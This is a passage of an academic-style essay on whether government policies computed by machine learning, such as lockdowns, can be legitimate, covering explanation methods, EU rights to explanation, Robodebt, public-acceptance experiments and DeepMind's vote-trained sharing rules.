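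Anthony's case is a more direct challenge, because the war is just and he cannot find out why. But he might still know that parliament voted for it and that a committee of elected members had examined the secret evidence. He would then know who had authorised the war and who was overseeing it, which is close to what Lazar asks for. If he could find out none of this, his government would be asking him to risk his life on its word alone.

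Brinkmann points out that his conclusion helps instrumentalists, who judge power by its results. Critics often object that nobody could know whether a government was legitimate by this standard, but the objection fails if legitimacy need not be knowable. A computed policy could then be legitimate because it had the best results, even if most residents could not verify them. But this would be little help to the ministry when it had to defend the policy in public. It could only tell residents to trust its experts, and residents would need some way to recognise which experts deserve trust.

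A more practical objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when lives are at stake. Most patients would choose the more effective treatment even if nobody understood how it worked. If a neural network controls epidemics better than any rule people can follow, it seems perverse to reject it.

Lazar replies that this would prove too much, because it would also favour a wise and kind dictator over a legitimate government. Medicine is also a special case, because doctors can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients in a good healthcare system have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. Governments often lack all three advantages. If a judge detains a defendant because software predicts that he would be arrested again, nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

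Lockdowns are more like the judge's decision than the treatment. A government can hardly assign whole countries to lockdown at random, and a minister may care about winning an election as well as controlling an epidemic. Screening travellers at a border is closer to medicine, since test results soon show whether the program was right. An opaque system is easier to accept there, and a government that wants to use one elsewhere has a reason to build a similar record first.

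Lazar's reply leaves open how much accuracy a society should give up for explanations when it has to choose. Nobody should insist on an intelligible rule if it would result in 100,000 extra deaths. But societies face this choice less often than the objection suggests, because a ministry can explain its objective, evidence and tests without simplifying the network. The same point answers the objection that human minds are also opaque. An official may not know what moved her to sign an order, but she can still say which procedure she followed and what evidence she had.

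### What can be explained about a learned policy

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that people often understate how much can be said about opaque systems. Developers can disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices even when nobody can follow the algorithm. Decision-makers often object that people would use this information to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg reply that decision-makers have interests of their own and may use secrecy to hide bias or poor work.

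The threat of gaming needs careful handling because people can also respond to disclosure in useful ways. If residents know that 100 hospital patients will trigger a lockdown, some may rush to the coast when the number reaches 95, but others may see their friends less, so that the number never reaches 100. Cofone and Strandburg do not count socially useful responses like the second as gaming. They also note that disclosure can be partial. A ministry could publish how often, and in which districts, its program had recommended lockdowns that later proved unnecessary, without helping anyone to evade the next one. If poor districts suffered most of the errors, that would be a reason to make the ministry disclose more.

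Researchers can explain the policy's choices as well as its design by breaking down its expected reward, comparing the chosen action with an alternative, or summarising the policy as a simple rule.

**Reward decomposition** splits the expected total reward into its components. It is exact in the example of the ministry that decides every Monday whether to restrict travel, and loses 10 points for a week of high infections and 4 for a week of restriction. The table shows the expected losses starting from a week with high infections, assuming the ministry acts optimally after that week.

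| Action this week | From high infections | From restrictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open | −41.5 | −12.6 | −54.1 |
| Restrict | −37.0 | −14.8 | −51.8 |

Restricting travel reduces the loss from infections by 4.5 points and adds 2.2 points of loss from restrictions. Dividing each figure by its weight converts it into weeks, which residents can judge more easily. With later weeks discounted, the restriction avoids 0.45 weeks of high infections and adds 0.55 weeks of restriction. It adds less than a full week because restricting now makes later restrictions less likely. The restriction is therefore worthwhile for anyone who thinks a week of high infections is worse than about 1.2 weeks of restriction. The ministry judged a week of high infections to be 2.5 times as bad as a week of restriction. Its policy of restricting only in high weeks stays optimal for any ratio up to about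 4.6, above which it would be best to restrict in low weeks too.

This explanation is very useful because a resident can replace the ministry's weights with her own and see whether she would reach the same conclusion. The method could also divide a collective reward by region. Hu and colleagues could have used it to show which regions lose when the others gain. It doesn't work as neatly for rewards that are not sums, such as the product of equality and productivity that Zheng and colleagues used for taxes.

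For a large problem, a neural network has to estimate each part. If each of the four estimates in the table could be wrong by one point, the difference between the totals could be wrong by four points, which is more than the 2.3 points separating the two actions. An explanation could then give the wrong reason or support the wrong action. The ministry can test the estimates by running the simulator thousands of times with each action and counting the weeks of infection and restriction. This checks the explanation only against the simulator, which may not match the real epidemic. A breakdown of the reward also cannot show what the designers left out of it.

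**Contrastive explanation** answers a question like "why close this border and not that one?" Suppose 8 in every 1,000 travellers from the east are infected, and 3 in every 1,000 from the south. Closing the eastern border stops 125 journeys for each infection it keeps out, and closing the southern one stops 333. If the designers treated one infection as equal to 250 lost journeys, the program will close the eastern border and leave the southern one open. The ministry can tell a hotel owner near the eastern border that the infection rate made the difference, and that the border will reopen when the rate falls below 4 in 1,000.

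Anyone with access to the program can check this by changing the infection rate and running it again. But in reality the figures change together, so if infections in the east fell by half, hospital admissions there would fall too. Changing one number alone may create a situation that never came up in training, where the network's response is weak evidence of what it would do in practice.

There are also many true answers to choose from. The eastern border would have stayed open if fewer travellers had been infected, but also if the designers had counted an infection as only as bad as 100 lost journeys. The first answer draws the hotel owner's attention to her neighbours' health, and the second to the ministry's values. A ministry that picks the explanation will be tempted to pick the first. The owner may also want to know why the ministry closed the border instead of testing everyone who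 crossed it. If the designers did not include testing among the possible actions, the program never compared the two.

Lazar recommends a related check for unequal treatment, which involves changing a feature that should make no difference, such as a person's race, while keeping the relevant features the same, and seeing whether the decision changes. Lazar concedes that this can miss discrimination, because software can infer race from other data. A program that never receives the ethnic make-up of a district might still respond to housing density in a way that closes minority districts more often.

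**Policy summaries** describe what a policy does across many situations. "Restrict travel when infections are high" is a complete summary of the ministry's policy in the two-state example. When the policy is a neural network, researchers can look for a simple rule that usually gives the same choice, then measure how often the two agree.

A high rate of agreement between a network and a simple rule that summarises it can be misleading. Suppose a network imposes 28 weeks of lockdown over two years. The rule "lock down when hospitals have more than 100 patients" reproduces 20 of them and never calls for a lockdown when the network does not, so the two agree in 96 of 104 weeks, or 92%. But the eight weeks that the rule misses may all be early lockdowns, imposed when the hospitals were nearly empty, which are the ones residents are most likely to dispute. Pan and colleagues' larger network behaved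 somewhat like this, restricting people before there was much visible sign of infection.

The government could avoid the problem by enforcing the simple rule instead of the network. The summary would then be perfectly accurate, and residents would know the rule in advance, as Lazar's account of legitimate power requires. The Greek border system's designers similarly chose risk scores that officials could follow. Whether this is wise depends on how much worse the simple rule performs, which the ministry can measure in the simulator and publish.

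If explaining each decision is impractical, Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests publishing stable principles on what a system is for and what it will not do. People would also receive a short letter of reasons when the consequences for them are serious, and would have a predictable way to ask for a second look. Abiri's main concern is whether the public recognises power as rightful, but the second look has value whatever the public believes, because it gives someone the job of correcting mistakes.

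All of these methods explain the policy by taking the reward function as given, so residents cannot learn from them why a good should have the weight it has, or why the ministry rather than somebody else should choose it.

### "Because it maximises the reward"

In the winter lockdown example, a program valued a life at €7 million and counted every euro once. It recommended the lockdown because locking down had the smaller total loss. This fully and truthfully explains the program's choice to a resident who asks why.

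Suppose, however, that she thinks losses to poor households should count double, and that staying open is then the better choice on the same forecasts. Repeating that the policy maximises the reward gives her no reason to change her mind, because she disputes the reward. The ministry would have to argue that its way of counting income losses is better than hers. The program's output cannot support that argument, because the program could have been run with either way of counting.

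The statement also conveys little by itself, because every policy is optimal for some reward function. If every outcome scores zero, for example, all policies have the same expected total, so even one that locks people up at random is optimal. A policy's optimality is therefore a reason to accept it only when people have a reason to accept the reward function it is optimal for.

A defender could answer that all justification has to stop somewhere, and that a judge who says she applied the law does not usually defend the law as well. The judge, however, can point to a legislature that had the authority to make the law. If parliament set the value of a life, the ministry can likewise point to parliament, but the resident's reason to accept that value then comes from parliament's authority. Saying that the policy maximises the reward would add only that the ministry had carried out parliament's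 instructions.

Explanation is more useful when people agree about values and disagree about facts. A resident may want to save lives but think that closing the stations makes no difference. A good explanation of the forecasts can show her that she is mistaken. It gives her access to a justification that already existed, rather than creating one.

### What European law requires

European law already gives people some rights to an explanation. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The customer asked a second Austrian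 court to enforce its decision, and that court asked the EU's judges what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its judgment, sets out how a firm must explain such an assessment to a customer. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It might be appropriate to give her a contrastive explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. If the firm thinks that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which will weigh the firm's interests against the customer's. National law may not impose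 a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

The ruling fits Vredenburgh's theory well, since it is meant to let people understand and challenge decisions about them. It is much less suited to a lockdown, because a program that closes a region based on total hospital admissions may not be using any one resident's personal data to decide about her. She would probably need another basis for a right to an explanation.

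Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

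Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, call the right to an explanation the AI Act's only individual right in the strict sense. The European Parliament added it late in the legislative process. Wendehorst and Dorffner consider it somewhat broader than the privacy law's rule on automated decisions, because it also applies when a human official makes the final decision, provided the system's output was of a kind that could materially influence that decision. A ministry therefore could not avoid the duty to explain just by having a minister sign whatever the program recommended.

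Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of decisions from high-risk systems, has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for classifying and controlling high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for those that Article 86 covers. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the Act's general application beginning in August 2026 as planned. People therefore have this right more than a year before the rules that define high-risk systems apply, and it is unclear how anyone could enforce it in the meantime. Public authorities that already use such systems have until August 2030 to comply with the Act's requirements for them.

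Even then, Article 86 might not cover a computed lockdown. The relevant list of high-risk systems includes some used in education, hiring, public benefits, emergency services, policing, border control and the courts. A system that selected individual travellers for health checks might well come under border control, but a program that a government used to decide when to close a region does not clearly belong in any of these categories. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is also unlikely to achieve much, because it applies only to high-risk systems and overlaps with the right in privacy law.

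Both laws are closer to Vredenburgh's view than to Lazar's, since they give an explanation to the person subject to a decision. A duty to explain a general policy to the public would have to come from elsewhere, such as parliamentary scrutiny or the ordinary law on how governments must give reasons.

### How an explanation exposed Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scandal shows what such explanations can achieve. An automated system sent thousands of people notices saying that the government had overpaid their benefits and they owed it money. Lazar reports that the errors fell most heavily on those who could least afford them. A class action against the government then revealed that the system relied on "income averaging".

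The rule of income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over the year, was unlawful even though its arithmetic is correct. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she has no income. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. A system that uses the average will treat her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight and calculate that she owes money.

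The students and pensioners who received these notices needed someone to tell them what rule the government was using. No neural network was involved, and a sentence or two would have been enough. The case supports Lazar's claim that explanations matter most when a decision is unjustified. It also shows why a duty to explain has to be enforceable, since the rule came to light through a lawsuit against the government.

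If the lawyers had instead found that the system was correctly applying a rule from the benefits legislation, the same kind of explanation would have helped the government's case by showing that officials were doing what parliament had authorised. The notices would then have been legitimate because of parliament's decision, and people who thought the rule unfair would have had to complain to parliament.

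## Do people accept restrictions more readily when a machine has computed them?

The available experiments give little support to the idea that people obey a restriction more willingly because a computer worked it out. A ministry that cannot justify a restriction as optimal might still hope for this effect, since computers have a reputation for objectivity and a program's rule may look less like a minister's whim. The effect would be a matter of perceived legitimacy, the belief of those governed that power over them is rightful. People tend to think worse of a political decision if a machine makes it alone, and about the same of it if a machine advises and people decide.

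### Machines that decide and machines that advise

In *With AI through the energy crisis?* (2026), Lünich, Roth and Starke build on an experiment about the European Union's budget that two of them ran in April 2019. In it, 572 volunteers from a German survey panel read about how the EU divides up its money. One group read that politicians make the decision, as they do now. Another read that an AI system would make it alone, using all the available data to get the best results. A third read that the system would propose a budget for politicians to pass. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, so the groups differed only in who they were told made the decision.

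On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AI's decision below the politicians' on whether people like them had a say (by 0.49 points), whether the process was fair and appropriate (0.35), whether it would achieve the EU's goals (0.22) and whether they accepted the result (0.35). When politicians had the last word, only the gap on having a say remained, at 0.26 points. These differences are modest, and participants rated the politicians poorly too, at only 1.9 on giving people a say. But the researchers had expected the AI to score higher than the politicians on achieving goals, and it scored lower.

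In the newer experiment, run in July and August 2022, 1,205 Germans read about one of two procedures for choosing where to build wind turbines. The sample had quotas to match the population in age, gender and education. Either an AI system, using data that included local opinion, or a council of citizens proposed the sites, and a public authority made the final decision. The AI-supported procedure scored 0.23 points lower on giving people a say. There was no significant difference on the other three questions, and the sample was large enough to make a real difference of more than 0.2 points unlikely.

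This is a fairly good result for AI, because citizens' councils exist to give people a say and most planning decisions don't involve them. Lünich and colleagues think the gap might be smaller if AI were compared with ordinary planning procedures. They also cite a survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions, and suggest that people are more pragmatic when they face a specific problem.

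Half of the participants also read a quotation from Germany's economics minister describing energy as a weapon. If a sense of emergency made people readier to accept AI, that would matter for lockdowns. The quotation made no significant difference, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine had probably already made energy a security issue for many who did not read it. People's opinion of wind power affected acceptance far more than who had proposed the sites, and those who liked turbines were much more likely to accept the decision under either procedure.

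### Coercion and benefits

Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* included decisions about policing and prison, which are closer to confining people to their homes than decisions about budgets and turbines are. They asked 294 Americans to rate short descriptions of a computer program making decisions for the government, and another 305 to rate similar decisions made by people. Each participant rated how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate in 30 descriptions, from −100 to 100. In a separate survey, 400 people had rated how critical each kind of decision is in someone's life, with higher numbers meaning more critical.

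The table shows the results for the program. The last column shows the gain in legitimacy when the government hires a professional to oversee the program, compared with only notifying people that a program makes the decision.

| Decision | How critical | Average legitimacy | Gain from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to repair | −8.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| How to divide school funds | 42.3 | −7.8 | 8.7 |
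| Where police patrol | 42.4 | −5.5 | 16.8 |
| Which health services a patient gets | 66.9 | −11.3 | 12.7 |
| Who gets parole | 66.2 | −13.5 | 19.0 |

Participants generally thought it less legitimate for a program to make more critical decisions. Whether a decision was coercive seems to have mattered less. They rated a program's decisions about police patrols as slightly more legitimate than those about school funds, which are about equally critical, but rated decisions about parole as slightly less legitimate than those about health services. Human oversight, however, raised the ratings for patrols and parole more than for the equally critical decisions about benefits. People may be willing to let a program help direct the police as long as a person oversees it.

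On average, a program with human oversight scored 8.9, one with only a notice −3.9, and one with neither −26.4. Human officials scored −8.7. The supervised program scored higher than the officials, but the comparison is uneven because the descriptions of human decisions did not mention any oversight.

Participants also forgave mistakes more easily when a program made them. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the error rate, their legitimacy ratings fell by 14.8 points for human officials but only 10.8 for the program. If this holds for lockdowns, a ministry might lose less support by blaming mistakes on its software than on its officials, but that would be little reason to think the software more legitimate.

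The same two researchers studied private companies in nine further American surveys of 384 to 538 participants each (Martin and Waldman, 2022, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*). They varied both the procedure and the outcome for the person concerned. In the survey that tested the two together, with 500 participants, an unfavourable outcome lowered the rating by 27 points. A right of appeal raised it by 8 points compared with notice alone, an impact assessment lowered it by 5, and human oversight made no significant difference. When the program had relied partly on race, ratings fell by about 40 points or more, and no procedure made up for this.

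These results qualify the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people often accept decisions that go against them if they think the process was fair. A fair process helps, but in the company survey it offset less than a third of the effect of a bad outcome, and a lockdown is a bad outcome for many of the people it confines.

Neither of these American studies tested whether giving people the reasons for a decision makes them more likely to accept it, and theorists disagree about this. Waldman and Martin cite one view that justifications make algorithmic decisions more acceptable, and another that people may accept such decisions more readily because a complex system is hard to question. If the second view is right, acceptance could be high where people are least able to check what the government is doing.

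### Restrictions on other people

The participants in these experiments judged decisions about parole and wind turbines that affected other people, and had to obey none of them. People's opinions can change a good deal when they are affected themselves. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which half of Germans accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of their home. Support for a computed curfew might fall similarly among those who had to stay in. But it might fall less, since a curfew protects the people it restricts, while a turbine's neighbours get little extra benefit from it.

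All of these experiments also took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they don't show what people think now that many use AI every day. In the wind experiment, participants who trusted AI more also rated the procedures as fairer, and the link was stronger when AI was involved. If trust in AI has changed since then, opinion has probably changed too, but the experiment doesn't show in which direction. People also don't seem to have one fixed attitude to machines. In *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, Lünich and Starke (2026) review surveys from several countries and conclude that perceptions depend on whether people see a system as transparent, fair, accountable and effective, and on who gains and loses from it. They also find differences between cultures.

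More recent evidence comes from people whose own travel was at stake. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared official documents about Canada's system for sorting visitor-visa applications with Reddit discussions from 2021 to 2025. The system sorts applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible, but only human officers can refuse a visa.

The Canadian government has disclosed quite a lot about this program. In its published impact assessment, it answered 65 questions about risk, though only nine asked for a long answer. The assessment rates the system's impact as moderate overall, and its impact on people's rights and freedoms as little to none. In a separate review, Canada's National Research Council praised the choice of a decision tree, a type of model whose steps people can follow.

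Applicants wanted different information. One described a friend who needed a visa for a layover of about four hours and had C$1,500 to spend in Canada. An officer refused the application, partly because the friend's finances were insufficient, and the applicant asked how much would have been enough. Others compared waiting times to estimate their own, or asked whether holding an American visa would speed up processing. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but worried that another refusal would hurt their later applications. Das and colleagues conclude that the disclosures serve auditors and leave applicants to piece together the criteria from one another's experiences.

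The posts do not measure public opinion. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts came from discussions specific to visitor visas, and applicants rarely mentioned the algorithm. Some of their frustration must be with the officers and the rules. Still, people who had been through the process often asked how to interpret a refusal instead of disputing Canada's right to issue it. A ministry that published the design and audits of its lockdown program could expect similar questions about what triggers a closure and how long it will last.

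### The best lockdown depends on who obeys

Ministries care about perceived legitimacy mainly because it affects compliance. But compliance is also an input to the calculation of the best measure, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the result to persuade people to comply.

Xuan, Balkin and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Policies for a Pandemic*, modelled Covid-19 in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania over 180 days from 15 March 2020. Each governor chooses what share of the state's people to lock down, and tries to minimise the state's own losses from lockdown, illness and death. The policies they call optimal form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no governor could do better by changing course alone. (All three states together might still do better by cooperating.)

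In the model, the rate at which infected people in state k infect people in state n is proportional to

$$(1-\theta \ell_n)(1-\theta \ell_k),$$

where ℓ is the share of a state's people under lockdown and θ is the share who comply. If both states lock everyone down, transmission between them falls to 1% of its normal rate when 90% comply, and to 0.01% when 99% do.

Xuan and colleagues computed the equilibrium for 99% and 90% compliance. When governors gave a fairly high weight to illness and death, they controlled the epidemic in both cases, but 90% compliance required a stricter lockdown, so people who obeyed had to sacrifice more because others didn't. When governors gave illness and death half that weight, they found it worthwhile to stop the epidemic with 99% compliance, but settled for a mild lockdown with 90%. New Jersey gave up early, and Xuan and colleagues think this led its neighbours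 to lift their restrictions later, since travellers from New Jersey would have kept infecting their residents anyway.

Which lockdown is best depends on how well people comply. If a government tells people to comply because its lockdown is the best one, and their compliance depends on believing this, the argument can become circular, because the lockdown may be best only if people believe it is.

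In the earlier example, a ministry decides every Monday whether to restrict travel. Suppose that when it restricts travel in a week of high infections, the chance of low infections the next week rises linearly with compliance, from 20% if nobody complies to 70% if everyone does. Restricting in high weeks is then optimal if more than about 49% of residents comply. Suppose also that if residents believe the restriction is optimal, 60% will comply, but otherwise only 40% will. The table shows the expected total reward, starting from a week of high infections.

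| What residents believe | Compliance | Restrict in high weeks | Never restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restriction is optimal | 60% | −63.2 | −67.3 |
| The restriction is not optimal | 40% | −71.0 | −67.3 |

The restriction is optimal if residents trust the ministry's calculation and not optimal if they doubt it, so either belief proves correct. The ministry cannot settle the matter by showing residents the calculation, because the result depends on the level of compliance the ministry assumed.

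A government can escape the circle by estimating from earlier restrictions how many people will comply for other reasons, such as fear of illness or respect for parliament, and computing the best measure for that number. This is sensible, but the compliance on which the optimum depends then comes from those other reasons, not from the measure being optimal.

Compliance could also depend on how a government makes its decisions. If people think a machine's decision is less fair, as participants in the EU budget experiment did, fewer of them may comply. Whether a lockdown is optimal could therefore depend on whether parliament or a program announces it. Xuan and colleagues' model cannot represent this effect because it treats compliance as a fixed number.

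### Why acceptance is not proof

Whether people accept a restriction is useful evidence about whether they will comply with it. The Developmental Leadership Program's *The limits of COVID compliance?* (2020), written in the first months of the pandemic, argues that lockdowns depend on people's willingness to follow rules that go against their own interests, and that arrests cannot sustain a lockdown for long. It cites an American study in which moral support for the rules and supportive social norms increased compliance with lockdown, but the threat of punishment had no effect.

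Public acceptance is much weaker evidence of legitimacy, because the public can be badly misinformed. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. They expect the public to misjudge automated systems especially often, because people stop questioning what they deal with every day and companies often keep the details secret.

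Waldman and Martin's results suggest how easily this could happen. They estimate that people would rate a program that is wrong 40% of the time but overseen by a professional slightly higher than one that is wrong 10% of the time and has neither oversight nor a notice. Yet participants were told only that the government had hired the professional, not whether the professional ever corrected a decision. A ministry could therefore gain considerable acceptance by appointing an overseer who approves everything. More people might then comply, falsely believing that someone was checking the program on their behalf.

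Those who study perceived legitimacy can reply that people's beliefs matter even when they are mistaken. If most people consider a lockdown illegitimate and ignore it, it will burden the few who obey while giving little protection, which is hard to justify on any theory. Making the others obey would take more force, which does harm of its own. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves defend research on public belief, partly because disapproval can push the powerful to behave better, and they cite the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple.

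Widespread rejection can also draw attention to a real fault in a measure. According to the Developmental Leadership Program, market traders and health workers in Malawi protested against a planned lockdown because they did not trust the government to protect the poor during it, and the high court temporarily blocked the lockdown. A government whose reward function counted only infections and lost output might have learned from those protests that it had left out the effects on the poor.

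On Raz's account, being able to get people to follow a common rule can give a body authority over them, so people's belief that a body is legitimate can help to create its authority. If commuters will stagger their journeys only for a ministry they regard as legitimate, their belief helps give its timetable authority.

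## Can a vote give a computed policy legitimacy?

People who vote on a lockdown, or elect the parliament that decides on it, take part in the decision, whereas people who tell a survey that they accept it only express an opinion. Voting might therefore give a policy the legitimacy that optimality, expertise and explanation cannot. In the most direct attempt to combine voting with reinforcement learning, researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained a program to design a rule that would win votes.

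### A rule designed to be popular

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, asked how a group should share money that its members have made together. In their game, four people play ten rounds. One player receives 10 coins every round, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a sharing rule called the "referee" pays it back to the players.

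Equal sharing returns only 0.4 coins to a player for each coin she contributes, so people gradually stop contributing. A libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins to her for each one, which encourages her to contribute but preserves the inequality between players. A liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, so someone who gives 2 out of 2 gets as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10. The table shows what each rule pays if the richer player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and the others contribute all 4 of theirs.

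| Rule | Richer player gets back | Each other player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player loses money by contributing. If she stops, each of the others gets only 6.4. A popular rule therefore has to favour the poorer majority without causing the richer player to stop contributing.

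Training the program on live games would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players. They used about 4,000 records of earlier play to train neural networks to imitate people's contributions. They had also found that people's votes depended mostly on their payouts relative to the coins they started with. They gave each simulated player this probability of voting for rule A over rule B:

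$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4d}}$$

Here d is how much more the player receives in total under A than under B, divided by the number of coins she gets each round. If she would receive one round's coins more under A, she votes for A with a probability of 80%.

The program then acted as referee in about five million simulated games, adjusting its rule to raise the expected number of votes it would win against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest known rival. Koster and colleagues tested the resulting rule on new people, used their behaviour to improve the simulated players, and trained the program again.

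The final rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Real players played ten rounds under this rule and ten under one alternative, then voted between them.

| Rival | Votes for the program's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
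| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came from the more equal games. In the most unequal ones the program's rule won 47.4% of the vote, which is not reliably different from a tie. The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. (The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives the program 63.3% against them.)

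### Popular rules and profitable rules

Later experiments by the same group changed how the program learns and what it maximises. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews one of them, *HCMD-zero* (2022), in which researchers do not need to choose a rival rule for training. The program starts with a random rule, and people vote between two games played under it. The games turn out differently by chance, and the program learns from which one people prefer. After about seven cycles of voting and retraining, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

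*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) trained a program to maximise players' total earnings instead of their votes. Four players depended on a pool of 200 units. Each round, a rule handed out units, and players kept some and returned the rest, which grew by 40%. The game ended if the pool ran out. Equal shares usually led to collapse. When shares were proportional to what each player last returned, anyone who once returned nothing received nothing from then on. The program learned to exclude such players for a few rounds, then draw them back with a generous offer. Under the program, players earned about 150% more than under the proportional rule, and earnings were more equal.

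The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the program. It divides units almost entirely by past contributions until the pool is nearly full, then shares them more equally. Players earned as much under this rule as under the program in one experiment, and less than under a retrained version of the program in another. Inequality was lower under the rule both times. Players clearly preferred the simple rule and thought it fairer and easier to understand. However, the researchers had explained to players how the rule worked and had told them only what the program was designed to achieve, so the explanation may account for some of the preference.

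*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies networks in which people exchange resources locally, so they may have different neighbours.

### Winning votes and receiving power

In their voting experiments, Koster and colleagues let players vote on the rules, which addresses one complaint about computed policies, that researchers build their own values into the objective. The program did better than people who were paid to win the same votes. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can find rules people like.

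The players' votes are much weaker evidence about lockdowns. The players had tried both rules before voting, but nobody can live through the same epidemic under two policies. They earned at most £8, and the researchers had chosen the game and the two options in each vote. The players had also volunteered, so the experiments could not show whether a vote makes it permissible to coerce someone who never agreed to take part. Players did not know which referee was a program, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred a human if they had known.

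The vote was decided by a weighted lottery rather than by majority. If three of the four players chose one rule, the group had a 75% chance of playing a final four rounds under it and a 25% chance of playing under the other. This gave players no reason to vote strategically, and it gave the minority some chance of getting its way. A country would be unlikely to decide whether to close its borders this way.

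Optimising a policy for votes does not authorise it, because nobody votes during training. The program maximises a prediction of how people would vote, and a prediction cannot give anyone power. A pollster who correctly forecasts that a candidate will win 60% of the vote cannot put her in office without an election. People who authorise a power can also limit it and take it back, and a simulated voter cannot do either on their behalf.

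Sætra and colleagues (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI" because democracy is more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy. The DeepMind researchers largely agree. Koster and colleagues deny that their results support "AI government" and would leave implementation to elected representatives. Tacchetti and colleagues say training on votes is only a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. Deliberation matters because people change their minds when they hear from those a measure would hurt, and a program trained on their earlier votes would then give them a policy they no longer want.

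### The case for equal influence

If a real vote can do what a simulated one cannot, something about voting must make power permissible. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that it is equality. The problem with power, on their account, is that some people decide for others, which makes them unequal. Restricting freedom cannot be the problem, because any society has to do it. Democracy avoids the inequality by giving each person the same capacity to affect the result. It does not guarantee a good result, and they do not claim that it does.

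Millions of people cannot take part directly in every decision about an automated system, and electing representatives instead seems to give a few people more influence than the rest. Stone and Mittelstadt, following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, reply that representatives can remain answerable to the public. For this, people must be able to choose them in fair elections, know and influence what they plan to do, and challenge what they decide.

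They also deny that equal influence requires voters to settle technical questions. Parliaments authorise insurance companies and set rules on their capital and on discrimination, but do not fix each customer's premium. Similarly, a parliament could decide what a lockdown program is for and which restrictions it may recommend, and leave engineers to design the neural network.

This division of labour is sensible but harder to apply than the example suggests. The value a reward function places on a life can determine whether a country locks down, even though it looks like a technical setting. Parliament would need to know which settings have such effects before it could leave the rest to engineers.

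Rich and well-connected people have more influence than others in every real democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this and conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees. Some procedures are too unequal to confer any, while others confer some despite being imperfect. On this view, a lockdown approved by an ordinary parliament is more legitimate than one a ministry imposes alone, but less legitimate than it would be in a more equal society.

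### Doubts about democratising AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds because, as Stone and Mittelstadt report, AI creates no new need for legitimation when governments use it within systems that are already coercive, or when it does not make coercion more pervasive. He also objects that participation takes time and money that not everyone can spare. Himmelreich would leave the control of AI to existing political institutions.

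Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the test is whether there is a new relation of power, not whether there is more coercion. They therefore object to the influence COMPAS gave its maker over pretrial detention, even though courts could already detain people. But they agree with Himmelreich that existing legislatures and regulators should do the authorising, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

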